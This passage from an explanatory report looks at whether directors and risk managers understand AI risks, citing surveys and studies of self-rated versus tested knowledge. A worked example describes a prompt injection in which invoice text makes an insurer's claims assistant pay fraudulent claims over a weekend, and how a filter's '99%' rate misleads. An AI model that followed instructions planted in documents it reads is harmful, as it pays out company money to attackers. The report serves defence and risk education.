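But timing probably matters for risk owners too. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, people scored better on security quizzes just after training but lost the gain within four to five months, or in one case within a month. The insurer would therefore do better to brief its risk owner in the week before an approval than to rely on an annual course.

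### Whether teaching attacks spreads them

Some managers worry that a course on attacks will create attackers. A handler who learns that a line in an invoice can trigger a payment might try it with a friend's invoice.

Outside criminals would gain little from such a course, because researchers have already publicly described thousands of attacks. Sharing working attack text or the details of a company's defences is more dangerous, and such details helped the attack program that Nasr and colleagues built. The insurer can teach handlers that documents may contain instructions without showing them wording that gets past its filter or telling them which payments skip human review. Its testers need the working text, but they can keep it to themselves.

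A dishonest handler is still a risk, but a payment limit applies to handlers too. If staff were kept ignorant, honest handlers would not recognise an attack.

### What surveys reveal about directors, risk managers and auditors

Directors describe their knowledge of AI very differently depending on the question. In a Deloitte survey, 66% said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025, *Governance of AI*). In an Institute of Directors poll of more than 600 UK directors, half cited limited experience (Hinks, 2025, *IoD*). But BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports that 75% of 274 board members rated their understanding as equal to their peers' or better.

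Both answers can be true, because a director can keep up with peers who know little. Chief executives were more critical, with nearly 40% of the 351 in a BCG survey saying that their boards lacked an informed view of how AI is reshaping growth strategy. However, chief executives are not neutral judges, because boards assess their performance.

In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), 63% of participating board members described their technical understanding of AI as basic, limited or non-existent, although 56% had taken some AI training in the past year. Participants chose to take part, and more than half used AI every day, so directors in general may know less.

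The figure is even lower when only experts are counted. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) reports that only 13% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, have a director with AI-related expertise. Axios also attributes the 66% figure to McKinsey, while Marks and colleagues present it as Deloitte's own, so anyone collecting such statistics could count one survey twice.

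People who manage risk for a living sound more confident. In a February 2026 survey of businesses by the insurance broker Gallagher, 93% of respondents said they knew the risks of AI "quite well" or "very well", according to ProgramBusiness' *Gallagher Survey Highlights Rising AI Adoption and Ongoing Risks* (2026). But in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which covers people in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, only 38% were confident in how well their board understands AI risks and acts against them.

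In the same poll, 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. Some of them may have jobs that do not involve this, but an insurer could usefully ask its own risk owner both questions.

Knowing more about a threat may also make people more worried about it. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud* reports a survey of 373 senior audit leaders in North America. Those who called themselves very or extremely familiar with AI-enabled fraud rated the risk to their organisation at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those with minimal familiarity. But auditors at companies that criminals often target may have had more reason to learn about it. The survey also covered criminals' use of AI, for example to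 forge invoices, not attacks on a company's own models.

### Self-ratings and tested knowledge

None of these figures comes from a test of what people know. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) explains that self-ratings measure what people think they know, which often differs from what they do know. It introduces AICOS, a 51-question test.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people rated their own knowledge and took a test. The correlation between rating and score was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.047 to 0.156, so the true value could be zero. In the AICOS study of 514 adults, test scores had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test but only 0.04 with self-ratings.

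All three studies came from one research programme and tested German-speaking adults, not risk managers. The largest also reported slightly inconsistent figures. But unless risk managers judge their own knowledge much more accurately than other people do, Gallagher's 93% measures confidence and is only weak evidence of knowledge.

Verí also looked for tests of whether someone can supervise an agent. A supervisor must give the agent only the permissions it needs, stop it when the plan no longer fits, and check its work instead of accepting its report that a task is complete. None of the review's 24 core publications contains a validated test of all these skills, so an organisation that wants to assess them will have to write its own exercises.

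### Does understanding lead to better decisions?

No known study tests whether risk owners who understand attacks on language models make better decisions about them. The closest evidence is about people other than risk owners, or outcomes other than the quality of decisions.

For example, after the old list of words stopped predicting performance, the researchers who studied boards made a new list that included recent kinds of AI and applied it to 2,788 large US companies. Woerner reports that 26% had at least three directors who qualified. These companies' return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' money) averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industries, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

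This is weak support for training risk owners. A word in a biography does not prove knowledge, and a company can earn high profits while taking reckless security risks. Successful companies may also find it easier to recruit such directors. The researchers changed the list after the first one had stopped working, so someone should check the new list against later results.

Two studies in Verí's review come closer to measuring decisions. In one, students' scores on a 20-question test about generative AI predicted how well they did on tasks with an AI tool better than their self-ratings did. In the other, people who scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire judged more accurately whether claims were true while using an AI fact-checking tool. Both studies tested people who use a model's answers, and neither asked them to decide what a model should be allowed to do.

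Researchers could test this question by giving 200 risk managers the same vendor's proposal, briefing a random half on how attacks work, and comparing how many in each half approve an unsafe design. Until someone does this, the case that risk managers need to understand how models work rests on reasoning about decisions like the following one.

### One decision, made twice

Suppose the insurer still uses the original claims assistant, which pays claims under $500 without human approval. The claims department wants to raise that limit to $5,000, which would save $150,000 a year in handlers' time. A vendor offers a $30,000-a-year filter that "blocks 99% of prompt injections". A manager has to decide whether the filter makes the higher limit safe.

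A manager who knows nothing about how these attacks work might start with the 30 suspicious emails that the security team found last year. If the filter misses 1% of them, the insurer can expect 0.3 successful attacks a year. At $5,000 each, the average loss would be $1,500 a year, compared with a net saving of $120,000. The arithmetic is correct, and the manager approves the filter and the new limit, then marks prompt injection as resolved in the risk register.

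Now suppose the manager understands the attack, and so asks the vendor what the 99% measures. The vendor says it tried 1,000 published attacks once each, and ten got through. The manager knows that a persistent attacker has a much better chance than 1%. The 30 emails are also only the ones somebody noticed.

The manager cannot reliably estimate the likelihood, so the next step is to assume that an attack has succeeded. The assistant has no limit on its total payments per day. An attacker who finds a wording that works on Saturday morning could send 50 invoices for $4,900 each before the handlers return on Monday. The insurer would lose $245,000, about twice what it hoped to save in a year.

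This manager keeps the $500 limit and has the developers add a limit of $5,000 a day to the payment software. The same weekend could then cost at most $10,000. The manager also asks to try the filter on the insurer's own invoices before paying for it, because the filter would now protect against a much smaller loss.

An experienced risk manager in any field might have asked "99% of what?" and worked out the largest possible loss, so ordinary good practice accounts for part of the improvement. The rest came from knowledge of language models, which required no mathematics or programming. The manager knew that no update was likely to close the remaining gap, that one successful wording could work in many emails, and that a filter looking for commands could miss a false statement like the one in the brake invoice.

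### What a risk owner should be able to explain

The better decision drew on a small set of facts about the system. Before approving a language model application, a risk owner should be able to explain the following in their own words:

- whose text can reach the model, including outsiders' text in the organisation's own files
- why the model may follow text that it was only meant to read, and why a filter or an update does not settle the matter
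- what the model's output can trigger before a person checks it, and which of its statements people rely on
- what a supplier's success rate measured, and what an attacker who keeps trying could do that the test did not cover
- the worst loss that a successful attack could cause, and which control outside the model sets that limit
- which changes would require a new decision, who can switch the system off, and how long that would take.

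The risk owner can leave it to specialists to understand how tokens become numbers and how developers train models to refuse, choose which filter to buy, set the privacy parameter ε and search the logs. Specialists also need to know the wording of current attacks, but the risk owner does not. The owner needs the specialists' conclusions and an honest account of how uncertain those conclusions are. If the owner cannot follow that account, the specialists should explain it again before anyone signs.

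The organisation should not ask risk owners to rate themselves on this list. Verí proposes realistic exercises in which one of the facts changes partway through, though nobody has yet tested whether they improve decisions at work. An exercise for the redesigned claims assistant could begin with the owner approving the drafting model, which reads one customer's file and has no web access. The supplier then offers an update that lets the model look up repair prices online. An owner who understands the approval will see that the update creates a way for a customer's medical details to leave the company, and will ask for a review before anyone installs it.
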